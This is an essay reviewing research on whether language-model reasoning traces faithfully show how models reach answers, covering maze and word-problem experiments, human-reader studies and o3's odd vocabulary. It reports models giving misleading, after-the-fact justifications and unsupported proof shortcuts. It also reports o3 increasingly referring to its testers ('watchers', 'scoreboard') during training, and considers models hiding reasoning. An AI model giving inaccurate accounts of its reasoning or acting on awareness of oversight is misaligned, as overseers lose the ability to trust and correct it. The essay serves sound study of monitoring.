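The airline chatbot's reasoning trace is primarily for the model's own use, and it has served its purpose if the model then gives a good answer, whether or not anyone else could follow it. A colleague's notes are different because she writes them partly for other people to follow. People will naturally read the trace as they would read such notes, since it is in ordinary English, such as "The customer seems to be in a hurry".

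Developers often train models on that basis. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of R1-Zero, an early reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded for correct answers in the right format, regardless of what the trace contained. A trace with a blunder therefore received the same reward as a flawless one if both led to the right answer. Most training of this kind works the same way, according to *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from Subbarao Kambhampati's research group at Arizona State University. Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning models, told Quanta Magazine he doubted that such training gives models an incentive to produce faithful traces.

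The words in a reasoning trace may keep their usual meaning even after a model is trained with rewards for better answers. Before this training starts, the model has learned from human writing that a conclusion tends to come after "therefore". Unless using the word differently led to better answers, the rewards would not push the model to change its usage.

### State over Tokens

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, argue that researchers should stop reading traces as accounts of reasoning and treat them as a state, which in computing means the information that a process needs in order to continue. They describe a model's progress with a simple rule:

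S₀ = the user's question

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

Here M(Sₖ) is the token that the model produces from the text so far, and ⊕ adds it to the end. The model keeps nothing else from one run to the next. (Real systems store some intermediate numbers to save time, but the model could recalculate them from the tokens, so they contain no extra information.) A single run can do only a limited amount of work, so the model has to spread longer work over many runs and pass its results forward in the tokens.

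Levy and colleagues compare a model producing a reasoning trace to a person alone in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds she forgets everything she has done. Before that happens, she can read the board and add one word. She might do several sums in her head and write down only the result, or use abbreviations that look like gibberish to anyone else. A visitor who read the board could easily misunderstand her work.

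Levy and colleagues distinguish reasoning tokens, the symbols in a trace, from reasoning text, which is the same symbols as an English reader understands them. The tokens help to produce the answer, but the text may not explain how the model reached it. They cite studies in which traces left out things that had influenced the answer, and one in which readers failed to identify which steps had caused which. A state also differs from a record because its purpose is to make the next step possible, so it need not show the thinking behind earlier steps.

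Levy and colleagues call text and state "completely different kinds of entities" that happen to share the same symbols, and think people have never met anything like this. That seems exaggerated. When a child doing long multiplication writes a small 2 above the next column, the 2 means two and also determines what she does next. Levy and colleagues could answer that the child has a memory and uses the paper only to supplement it, whereas the model has nothing but the tokens. This makes the tokens more important to the model, but it doesn't show that they work differently from the child's 2.

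### Catalan numbers plus ten

Their best argument that tokens could work differently uses the Catalan numbers, a sequence that comes up in counting problems and begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. To find the next number, multiply the first number so far by the last, the second by the second-last and so on, and add up the products. After 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, this gives

(1 × 14) + (1 × 5) + (2 × 2) + (5 × 1) + (14 × 1) = 42

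A simple program can add each new number to a list and reread the whole list at the next step, much as a model reads its trace. The list contains the results but none of the multiplications, so a reader can't tell from it how the program works. The program could even calculate two numbers at a time and write down only the second, which would leave 1, 5, 42.

Now suppose the program adds ten to every number it writes, so that the list becomes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. At each step it subtracts ten from everything on the list, does the same calculation as before, adds ten to the result and writes it down. At the end it subtracts ten from 52 and answers 42. The program works just as well, but anyone who reads the numbers as having their usual values will think it has gone wrong, because the number after 24 would then be 1,002.

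The example shows that a symbol can play a role in a computation without having its conventional meaning there. A textualist who insists that "24" still means twenty-four is right about the language but will misjudge the program. Levy and colleagues suggest that "I need to reconsider this approach" might similarly encode something unrelated to second thoughts.

Levy and colleagues leave open whether models usually do anything like this. Someone has to design a program that adds ten, whereas a language model learns from text in which "24" nearly always means twenty-four. They accept that this training may favour ordinary meanings, because a code would look unlike the training text or require extra work at each step.

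One way to investigate is to change a symbol and see how the output changes. If an experimenter changes 24 to 25 in the coded list, the program will output 44, which shows that it treats 25 as 15. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, did something similar with a small language model they had trained to multiply. In the trace for 8493 × 7, they changed a carried digit from 2 to 4, and the model wrote 59471 instead of 59451. A person who found a 4 there would have written the same answer, so the digit had its ordinary meaning.

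Some of these changes had no effect, most often because the model had learned a shortcut, such as copying a number instead of multiplying it by 1. The model did about as well when Zhu and colleagues removed the words around the numbers from the training traces, leaving only numbers and symbols. The experiment shows that a trace can be a working state and still mean what it appears to mean. But the researchers had trained the model on traces that used digits in the ordinary way, so we can't conclude that this would happen without guidance.

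### Traces about the wrong maze

Does a trace have to be about the problem at all? In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find a path through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example consisted of a maze, a trace and a correct path. The traces came from A*, a standard search method, and listed the squares A* had considered, with each square's distance from the start and estimated distance to the goal. Because A* follows exact rules, a program could check whether a model's trace obeyed them.

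The researchers then trained another model on swapped traces, pairing each maze with the trace for a different one. This model never produced a valid trace for the maze it was given. It still solved 83.3% of new mazes, compared with 79.9% for the model trained on correct traces and 10.0% for a model trained without traces. When the researchers swapped only some of the traces, accuracy fell at first and then recovered as the proportion of swapped traces grew. They concluded that it matters more for traces to be consistent than correct.

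Further training that rewarded only correct paths could also weaken the connection between traces and answers. In one model, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In another model, that share stayed close to 98%, so the decline isn't inevitable.

These results are a serious problem for the view that traces help because of what their words mean. They also fit poorly with State over Tokens, because a trace about another maze presumably contains no intermediate results about this one, whether in plain English or encoded. Perhaps extra tokens of any kind let a model do more computation, which would also explain why strings of dots can help. In Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati, a co-author of the maze study, compared traces to mumbling to jog one's memory. On his hypothesis, they make the model more likely to retrieve something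 useful from its training, and the particular words barely matter. The accuracy figures fit either explanation.

### Right answers with invalid traces

Puduppully and colleagues, who also include Kambhampati, ran similar tests with artificial word problems. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (part of the intestine). A salt marsh has 3 more manatees than that, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs the marsh contains. Arithmetic in these problems starts again from 0 at 23, as a clock does at 12. A correct trace therefore has 21 manatees with 21 glands each, then 21 + 18 = 16 organs per manatee, and 21 × 16 = 14 organs in the marsh.

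The researchers trained models the size of GPT-2 on problems needing up to 15 operations and used a program to check every step of the models' traces. At 15 operations, only 0.5% of the main model's correct answers came with an invalid trace. At 23 operations, the hardest level, the model answered 2,376 of 4,096 problems correctly, but 750 of those answers (31.6%) had invalid traces. Just over half of these invalid traces looked fine on their own, and the program found the mistake only by comparing the trace with the problem.

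The check is strict enough to reject a trace that works out a manatee's organs by adding its 18 ilea to the number of manatees in the marsh instead of the number of glands, even though both numbers are 21 and the total is right. The step is absurd as prose, because a manatee is not one of its own organs, but harmless as a working state, because the next step needs only the total. Some of the 750 answers may also have been right by luck, since a model that always answered 0 would be right about 15% of the time.

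Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on damaged traces. In the mildest version, they shuffled the tokens in the first 10% of sentences, which held 21% of all tokens. None of the resulting model's traces passed the check, but it solved 60.1% of the hardest problems, slightly more than the 58.0% solved by the model trained on correct traces. Most of each trace was still intact, however. With 30% of the sentences shuffled, accuracy on the hardest problems fell to 27.8%.

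A model trained on swapped traces solved 81.7% of problems in the training range. That sounds impressive until one compares it with the model trained on no traces at all:

| Traces used in training | Mazes solved (Valmeekam and colleagues) | Word problems of up to 15 operations solved (Puduppully and colleagues) | Word problems of 23 operations solved (Puduppully and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
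| Correct | 79.9% | 100.0% | 58.0% |
| Swapped | 83.3% | 81.7% | 17.4% |
| None | 10.0% | 87.6% | 17.7% |

Irrelevant traces helped greatly with mazes but not at all with word problems. Relevant traces made the most difference on word problems harder than any in the training data, so what a trace is about seems to matter for some tasks.

The same study gives a reason not to infer too much from a trace that looks intelligent. Earlier researchers had noticed that models trained on these problems calculated only the quantities they needed, and took this as a sign of planning. But the training traces also contained only necessary steps, and models trained on traces with unnecessary steps produced unnecessary steps. When Puduppully and colleagues changed only the quantity a problem asked for, the model sometimes still calculated towards the original one.

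These figures don't measure how often traces are unfaithful. A model might reach the right answer through bad reasoning and report that reasoning accurately in an invalid trace. It might also produce a valid trace that has little to do with how it reached the answer. Puduppully and colleagues say they did not measure faithfulness, and that useful reasoning may have taken place inside the model even when the trace is invalid. They also warn against applying results from such small models directly to the leading ones.

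### Unfaithful traces on ordinary questions

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) tested much larger models, including commercial ones, by asking each question in both directions, with no hints or tricks. When asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no 198 times out of 200. One of its traces gave the reason that India is in the northern hemisphere. The correct answer to the reverse question, whether the salt flat is south of the river, is yes, but the model answered no 126 times out of 200. One of those traces included the argument that "south" means little when two places are on different continents.

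Each trace looks reasonable by itself, but together they suggest that the model was biased towards answering no and produced an argument to fit. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model did far worse on one than the other and its errors matched a general bias towards yes or no on questions of that type.

By this test, GPT-4o-mini did worst, with unfaithful traces on 13.49% of 4,834 pairs. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering. The researchers call such cases "real, though rare". Rates in an earlier version of the study ranged from 3.2% to 19.6%, but fell when the researchers removed more of the ambiguous questions. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures may not describe current models.

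The test could be wrong in either direction. A model might remember different facts when the wording changes, which would be inconsistent but not unfaithful. That can't explain every case, because in some pairs the model used the same facts and changed only its argument. A model that gives consistent answers may still produce a trace that doesn't show how it reached them. Arcuschin and colleagues accept that their test can reveal unfaithfulness but can't prove faithfulness.

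They also examined correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition. One problem asks for which *n* the equation 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its reasoning mode, tried one set of numbers for *n* = 2, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every *n* from 2 upwards. In a separate conversation, the same model judged this step invalid. Levy and colleagues could say that the missing examination might have happened inside the model, since a state needn't include everything. That is possible, but the model offered no proof, so the reading is generous. Models trained to reason took such shortcuts less often than comparable models without that training.

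Levy and colleagues sometimes write that traces are not faithful explanations, and sometimes only that they are not reliably faithful. The evidence supports the second claim much better. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude from it that a trace is more useful for finding reasons to distrust an answer than for certifying that the answer is sound.

### Could a trace log a system's thoughts?

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers (2025) explains what a faithful trace could be useful for. He wants researchers to achieve what he calls thought logging, a running list of an AI system's most important beliefs, goals and degrees of confidence. A list of concepts would not be enough, because the concepts of killing and of humans could both be active whether the system is representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". The log would also need to record whether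 the system has the thought as a goal or as a belief about what somebody else will do.

Researchers have found patterns inside models that correspond to concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge, but working out how a model combines concepts into whole thoughts is much harder. A trace already consists of sentences, some of which state goals or probabilities. Chalmers therefore calls traces "pre-interpreted" and says that in the best case they could serve as a thought log. People who think aloud often give some insight into their reasoning, and he finds it natural to hope that models might too.

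Chalmers is cautious about the hope that reasoning traces will reveal a system's beliefs and goals, because traces are often unfaithful and probably leave out important ones. They also reveal little about systems that don't use them to reason. Researchers could try to train such a system to report its internal states accurately, but Chalmers points out that this is the problem of thought logging again.

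The program that adds ten raises a further difficulty, since a trace is pre-interpreted only if its words have their ordinary meanings. If they don't, an interpreter is in the situation David Lewis imagined in 1974, where we have to work out the beliefs, desires and language of a man called Karl from physical facts alone. Levy and colleagues ask for something similar when they urge researchers to decode traces. But an interpreter of traces rarely has to start from nothing. Zhu and colleagues predicted the effect of a changed digit by assuming that the digit had its usual meaning. The interpreter can take the ordinary English meanings of the words as a first guess and check it against what happens inside the model.

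### When does the model have its answer?

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. Probes are small programs that predict a model's final answer from its internal activity while it is still generating the trace. The study compared them with a monitor that had access only to the trace. On easy questions that mostly tested recall, the probes identified the answer far earlier than the monitor could. The models had apparently settled on an answer but kept producing text that looked like deliberation. On difficult science questions, the study found signs of genuine reasoning.

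Valmeekam and colleagues had warned against treating a word like "aha" in a trace as a sign of sudden realisation. Boppana and colleagues found that such moments, and reversals of earlier steps, occurred almost exclusively in traces where the probes showed a large change in the expected answer. The words therefore seem to be connected with something like a change of mind. But this evidence is about whole traces, and the change need not happen at the "aha".

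In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied nine models on seven sets of problems. They estimated at each step whether the model had settled on the correct answer and whether the trace had stated it. The two matched on 61.9% of steps, and the match tended to be worse where traces improved accuracy most. This is evidence against the hope that traces are always more faithful on tasks that need them, which would make the least trustworthy traces also the least important.

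The monitor used by Boppana and colleagues could infer the answer before the trace stated it, whereas Li and colleagues counted a mismatch until then. An accountant who has a total in mind and adds up the column again before announcing it would score poorly on Li and colleagues' measure, even though she really is adding it up. A low score therefore shows that a trace is a poor guide to when the model had its answer, which is less serious than being wrong about why the model chose it.

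In 58.0% of the mismatches, the estimated answer had already stabilised but the trace continued. Li and colleagues replaced the text of some of these later steps with other text and found almost no effect on accuracy. This suggests but doesn't prove that the steps did nothing, because a check that finds no mistake also leaves the answer unchanged. To find out whether "Let me check that" introduces a real check, an experimenter would have to plant a mistake earlier in the trace and see whether the model corrects it.

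## Do readers recover what a reasoning trace does?

Someone reading a trace usually can't run experiments on the model, so she has to judge from the words which steps mattered. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested how well people do this. (The three later wrote *State over Tokens* with a colleague.)

### Deleting a sentence

The researchers had two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solve 15 school mathematics problems, which both models got right, and split the 30 traces into sentences. To find out whether a later sentence depended on an earlier one, they deleted the earlier one, kept everything else, and had the model write the later one again. If its meaning changed, it had depended on the deleted sentence. In symbols:

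sᵢ → sₜ if and only if M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without sᵢ)

Here q is the problem, M gives the model's next sentence, and ≉ means that two sentences differ in meaning. The researchers never deleted the sentence just before the target, because the model would have written it again. They had the model always choose the most probable token, so that a change could not be due to chance. Another language model rated how similar the old and new sentences were, and the researchers kept only the clear cases.

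They then recruited 80 native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree, gave them all the same 50 questions, and paid bonuses for high scores. Each question showed a trace up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which the target depended on. As a hint, it also showed the beginning of what the model had written when that one earlier sentence was missing.

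On average, participants chose the right sentence 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best score was 48% and the worst 12%. People with a scientific background did no better than others, and neither did people who already knew about reasoning traces. Spending longer on a question didn't help.

Fish would have expected people with similar training to agree, and the participants often did. On 25 of the questions, at least half of them chose the same sentence. But Levy and colleagues report that the majority was right on only 10 of these (40%), where guessing would have given about six. (Their abstract says 42%, which is not possible with 25 questions.)

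Participants scored 37.8% on traces by DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% on traces by Qwen3-32B. The Qwen3-32B score is below chance, which suggests that participants weren't guessing. They seem to have had a fairly consistent idea of what makes one sentence depend on another, and with Qwen3-32B it tended to lead them to the wrong sentence. Levy and colleagues call the failure universal, but the gap of 17 percentage points suggests that these dependencies are easier to identify in some models' traces than in others'.

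### James's sprints

In one problem, James runs three sprints of 60 metres, three times a week, and the question is how far he runs in a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The hint shows that without one of the earlier sentences the model would have begun "So first, maybe I should find". The four candidates are:

- A: a remark that James is doing sprints
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the length of each sprint
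- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: "First, let's understand the components here."

The model might write the target sentence even without B, because it would still have the problem, which also gives the length of a sprint. Readers would naturally choose B because it mentions the 60 metres. Levy and colleagues print the question for readers to try, without the answer. The hint shows only that the model started to make a plan instead of writing the target sentence.

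A reader who chooses B may have understood the prose even if B is wrong. B would be right if the question were which sentence supports the claim that each sprint is 60 metres. But the participants had to predict what the model would write if a sentence were missing. They needed to know whether the model could get the same information elsewhere and which phrases tend to follow one another in its output.

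Looking for repetition would have helped with some questions but not others. In a problem about sheep, the target sentence multiplies Seattle's 20 sheep by four to get Charleston's. Readers most often chose an earlier statement that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. The trace repeats this just before the target, so a careful reader could have ruled it out. But a reader who ruled out every repeated fact would also have ruled out the right answer, "Seattle has 20 sheep", because the problem and another sentence in the trace give the same number.

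Some of the dependences make no sense as prose. In a problem about buying glasses, the model works out a total of $64 and then writes "Wait, is that right?" Most participants thought the question depended on the calculation of the discounted price, but it depended on the opening words, "Okay, let's see." When the researchers deleted those words, the model went straight on to state the total.

Perhaps the model was almost as likely to state the total as to question it, and a small change to the text changed which it did. Because the model always chose the most probable token, the test would count a tiny shift in probability as a dependence if it changed which token was most probable, but would miss a much larger shift that didn't.

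A dependence that readers correctly identify may still be unimportant. In a problem about a dance class, most participants correctly saw that "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4" depended on "Let me calculate 25% of 16." Without the sentence about 25%, the model instead began to multiply 16 by 0.25, which also gives 4.

The experiment is strong evidence that, at least on easy mathematics, neither one reader's interpretation of a trace nor a majority's is a good guide to the causal role of its sentences. It doesn't suggest that people misunderstand the sentences themselves. A textualist who thinks that B gives the length of James's sprints is right about B, whatever effect deleting it has.

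### The probability of the final answer

A sentence can also matter because it changes what the model finally answers. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure this with a quantity from reinforcement learning called advantage. Let s be the problem and the trace so far, and let a be the next step. V(s) is the probability that the model, continuing from s, will end with the answer that it in fact gave. Q(s, a) is the same probability once the model has written a. The advantage of the step is the difference:

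A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The researchers estimated these probabilities by having the model continue the text 50 times from each point in the trace and counting how often it reached the same answer. Suppose 26 of the 50 continuations from just before a step reach that answer, and 47 of the 50 from just after it do. The advantage of the step is then 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42.

In one trace about a geometry problem, the model wrote, "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A." It had given one point a coordinate with the wrong sign, and the probability of its final answer rose from about 52% to about 94% with this step. Eighty-five steps earlier, it had written, "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup. Let me check again," but that step had no effect.

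Du and colleagues say that nobody could tell from the words alone which of the two steps was more important. That is a slight exaggeration, since only the later step gives a possible location for the error, and a reader who checked the coordinates would have found it. But she would have had to do the geometry herself, and she still wouldn't know whether the model would have caught the mistake a few lines later anyway, which is part of what advantage measures.

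With only 50 continuations, a small difference could easily be due to chance, so the researchers pooled results from neighbouring steps where the probability was steady. They called a step consequential only if they could be 95% sure it changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2% of steps met this standard in the traces used for the main tests, which came from a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with thinking mode off.

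### Language models as readers

Du and colleagues then tested whether other language models could pick out the consequential steps by reading. These judges received the problem, the correct answer and the whole response, and estimated each step's advantage. The researchers also trained the same models further on measured probabilities and called the trained versions critics. The study did not test human readers.

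The researchers scored each model on how well it ranked the steps. A perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one about 0.02, because consequential steps are rare. Even a perfect reader could not be expected to score 1, because the measurements are uncertain. To estimate a realistic ceiling, they ranked the steps using half of the continuations and checked that ranking against the other half, which gave a score of about 0.6.

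The best judge scored 0.065, about three times chance but only a ninth of the ceiling. Judges did somewhat better when the final answer was wrong. Of the steps they ranked highest, at most 19% were consequential in responses with wrong answers, and at most 15% in responses with right ones. Training made a much bigger difference for wrong answers than for right ones:

| Final answer | Measure | Random ranking | Trained critics | Ceiling |
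|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Ranking score | About 0.02 | 0.28–0.30 | About 0.6 |
| Wrong | Share of top-ranked 0.5% of steps that were consequential | About 2% | 55–60% | 61–62% |
| Right | Ranking score | About 0.02 | 0.065–0.10 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Right | Share of top-ranked 0.5% of steps that were consequential | About 2% | 8–16% | 72% |

The critics did well on wrong answers, but Du and colleagues warn that this task may be easier than it seems. In those responses, the consequential step is often the one where the model states its final answer, which it sometimes appears to invent at that point. A critic can do well by picking out such steps without understanding the rest of the response. In responses with right answers, the consequential steps are more likely to be the ones where the model works out how to solve the problem, and the critics mostly missed them.

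Larger critics did little better than small ones, which suggests that the text may not contain much more information about a step's importance. But a better reader might notice something all of these models missed. A good mathematician, for example, might recognise the step that makes a hard problem easy, though she would still have to guess whether this particular model was going to find that step anyway.

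### Two measures compared

The two studies measure different effects. Deletion shows whether a sentence affects the wording of a later one, while advantage shows whether a step affects the final answer. "Okay, let's see" determined whether the model questioned its total for the glasses, but may not have affected whether it answered $64.

Levy and colleagues took their problems from GSM8K, a standard collection of school mathematics questions. When Du and colleagues tested smaller models on the same collection, correct responses very often contained no consequential step, because the model would have reached the same answer anyway. The human participants may therefore have been looking for influential steps in traces that had few of them. People might do better on harder problems, where some steps do change the outcome, although the judges did poorly on competition mathematics.

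Advantage can also be low for a step that the answer really needs. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the model will write a certain step next. If it does, it has a 95% chance of reaching its answer, and if it writes anything else, the chance is 45%. Before the step, the probability of the answer is

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90

so the step has an advantage of only 0.05, even though it is 50 percentage points better than the alternatives. Du and colleagues prove that the two figures are always related in this way:

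effect compared with other steps = A(s, a) / (1 − p)

where p is the probability that the model would write the step. In the example, 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.50. They didn't measure the left-hand side, because it is hard to say when two differently worded steps count as the same.

Du and colleagues accept that a necessary step can have no advantage. In their view, a low advantage correctly shows that the step added nothing to what the model was already going to do. This helps find turning points, but it doesn't mean that someone could replace every other step with nonsense and still get the same answer.

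A sentence can even be faithful without having much effect. The researchers gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 posts from people asking whether they had behaved badly, and had it answer each with and without a remark that an expert thought the writer was not in the wrong. The remark clearly influenced the model, which sided with the writer in 37% of cases without it and 95% with it. But only 15% of the traces written with the remark contained a consequential step, compared with 58% of those written without it.

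In one of these traces, the model mentions the expert's opinion and then concludes that the writer was not in the wrong. The probability of that answer had been close to 100% from the start. A reader who thinks the expert's opinion influenced the model is probably right, but the influence came from the prompt, and the trace's sentence about the expert added almost nothing.

### What a reader can learn from the text

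A reader can often tell whether one sentence supports another, since this doesn't depend on how the model works. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that links each claim in a trace to its premises and checks both for errors. In one example, a trace dates the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope to 1992 and then subtracts 1992 from 2025. The subtraction relies logically on the date, and anyone can look up the date and see that it is wrong. But the logical link doesn't show whether the date sentence caused the subtraction, since the model might still have subtracted 1992 if someone had deleted that sentence.

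Following these links can still be hard. Before building the tool, Chen and colleagues surveyed nine experienced users, several of whom lost track of how premises led to conclusions when a trace branched or corrected itself. Layout also affects how well people spot errors. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people reasoning by GPT-5 in six formats, some of it with a planted error. People preferred formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they were better at noticing and locating errors in plain step-by-step text. They also flagged correct reasoning as wrong more often in the formats they preferred.

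People may also want to know whether to believe the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates difficult questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with DeepSeek-R1's answers, half of which were wrong. People who saw only the solution judged 53.8% of the answers correctly, and those who also saw the trace judged 60.4% correctly. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right.

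Their figures don't quite support this. People accepted 76.0% of the right answers with the trace and 60.9% without it. The overall accuracy figures imply that they accepted about 55% of the wrong answers with the trace and 53% without it. So the traces seem to have helped people to recognise right answers but not to reject wrong ones. Each group had only 25 people, so some of the difference may be chance. A third group, who saw arguments for and against each answer, were also right 60.4% of the time, but they accepted only about 47% of the wrong answers. A reader with no other way to check an answer may do better to ask for the case against it than to rely on the trace.

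An engineer who reads the airline chatbot's trace can see without an experiment that it gives the rule as 24 hours from booking, and that the reply leaves out "from booking". To find out whether the trace's remark about the customer's hurry caused the omission, she would have to run the model with and without that remark. If the replies were equally short, the hurry might still be the cause, because the customer's message could have led the model to be brief before it wrote the remark.

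## When a reasoning trace uses words in unfamiliar senses

The participants in Levy and colleagues' experiment read sentences that any English speaker could follow, but still misjudged what those sentences did. Some traces are much odder. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes one by OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that starts in plain English and ends "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". These words are all in the dictionary, but their definitions don't help a reader interpret the passage.

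### The vocabulary of o3

Such words are not occasional slips. 1a3orn cites figures on which "marinade" was 8,344 times as frequent in o3's traces on science questions as in ordinary human text. (The ratio makes the habit look more extreme than it is, because "marinade" is rare outside recipes.)

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, March 2026) tracks some less conspicuous words through a part of o3's training, before any safety training, in which the model was rewarded for doing tasks well. The researchers gave versions of the model from different points in this training five made-up scenarios and looked at how they used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". The early versions rarely used these words. Later versions used them more often, and more of the uses referred to something outside the scenario's story that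 was checking or scoring the model. In a scenario about a game, for instance, "scoreboard" might refer to part of the game in an early version and to the marks the model expected from its tester in a later one.

This is better evidence of a new sense for some of the words than for others. The same report finds that o3 wrote more and more about oversight as training went on, so it would have needed words for observers more often anyway. "Watchers" already means people who watch, but "aggregator" doesn't normally mean an examiner, so its sense seems to have changed more.

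The name "Redwood" also became vague. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes wrongly attributed a test to Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI says the model seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or testing, much as British people call any vacuum cleaner a hoover, so it may not be mistaken about who ran the test. In the five scenarios, "Redwood" appeared more often than "OpenAI".

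OpenAI separates these words from "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows", which sometimes appear where a trace degenerates. Researchers can find words of the latter kind by comparing how often they appear in traces and on the web. "Watchers" took a lot of reading to spot, presumably because it fits into an otherwise normal sentence.

### Three explanations

The words may have a stable sense in the model's usage. A model might start using an English word slightly oddly, reach the right answer more often when it does, and drift further from the usual sense as training continues. Its usage would then be consistent but misleading, like the program that adds ten to every number it writes.

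The words could instead be by-products of training with no function. Rewarding a correct answer makes everything in the trace before it a little more likely, including the parts that didn't help. If a model happens to repeat "illusions" after a good piece of algebra, the reward also reinforces the repetition. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins a few big games in red socks and then wears them to every big game.

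A third possibility is that the traces are compressed but ordinary prose, which outsiders misread as they might a stranger's lecture notes. DeepSeek V3.2 drops verbs and spaces late in its traces, and has shortened "Dog" to "Dg" in a puzzle about animals. "Dg" takes two tokens, one more than "Dog", so the abbreviation looks more like an imitation of human note-taking than an efficient new language.

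1a3orn proposed deleting the words to tell the first two explanations apart. The other predictions below follow fairly directly from each explanation.

| | Stable sense of its own | By-product with no function | Compressed ordinary prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in different contexts | The word refers to the same thing each time | The word may recur, but with nothing in common between its uses | The word keeps an ordinary or technical sense, with much of the sentence missing |
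| Deleting the word | Accuracy falls, perhaps a lot | Accuracy hardly changes | Accuracy falls if nothing else supplies the information |
| Replacing the word | A synonym for the new sense works, but an unrelated word doesn't | Any word works | A fuller English phrase works |
| Different models | They develop different senses, unless one learns from another's traces | They pick up different habits, depending on accidents of training | They use similar shorthand, because they all learned from human notes |

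The explanations are compatible. "Watchers" might have a sense while "marinade" has none, and a word that began as an accident might later become useful.

The recurrence of a strange word is, on its own, weak evidence that the word has a particular sense. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes a project from autumn 2025 in which researchers trained small models on mathematics problems while making their choice of tokens unusually random. In one problem, a woman wants an $800 phone, can trade in her old one for $240 and earns $80 a week. The model correctly calculated that she needs seven weeks, but it scattered Korean, Thai and bits of computer code through the calculation. Some odd tokens, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", appeared in separate training runs with different random starting points. Yet when the researchers read the traces,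 the strange tokens seemed to do nothing in nearly every example, and the legible parts contained all the arithmetic.

The same researchers tried to get a model to develop a working shorthand by rewarding it for staying near a set number of tokens. When the target was 50 tokens, the model mostly stopped calculating and padded its text to the right length. Asked how many metres one runner beat another by, it twice wrote "The result is 14 meters", which was wrong. A larger model might have done better, but pressure to be brief evidently doesn't always produce a compact language.

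Deletion is also a less decisive test than the table suggests. A model used to seeing "marinade" in its traces may do worse without it merely because the text looks unfamiliar. The project therefore recommends training one copy of a model on traces with the gibberish removed and another on the unedited traces, then comparing the two.

A word can be useful to a model without meaning anything. In one of o3's traces, the model repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times each, writes "Ok I'm going insane. Let's step back", and returns to the task. 1a3orn suggests that such repetition might help a model get unstuck, as a walk helps a person. In a comment on 1a3orn's post, the AI researcher Arun Jose suggested that odd words might give the model more forward passes in which to compute. He expected that removing them would make its answers only slightly worse. On either account,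 if removing "disclaim" made the answers slightly less accurate, a reader could not infer from that what the word means.

Another suggestion is that models use strange words to hide their reasoning from people. 1a3orn doubts this because a model would have more reason to hide something on tests of alignment than on science questions, yet "marinade" was less common on the alignment tests (6,943 times its normal frequency) than on the science questions (8,344 times).

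### Fourteen models and a second host

If training on right answers tends to push models away from readable English, other models besides o3 should show the effect. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, tested 14 models on difficult science questions. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their traces, then returned to coherent English in their final answers. Claude models' traces were more legible. Traces became less legible as the questions got harder, which is worrying for anyone hoping to supervise models by reading them.

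To test whether the illegible text was useful, Jose cut reasoning traces from Alibaba's model QwQ at the point where another language model judged them illegible. He then made QwQ answer immediately, using only the legible part. Accuracy fell by 53%, and Jose took this to suggest that the illegible text contributed to performance.

But the cut also removed any clear reasoning that came later. In the trace about the phone, the first foreign characters appear before the model has subtracted anything, so a cut there would remove the whole calculation. The fall in accuracy shows that something after the cut was useful, and it may have been ordinary arithmetic.

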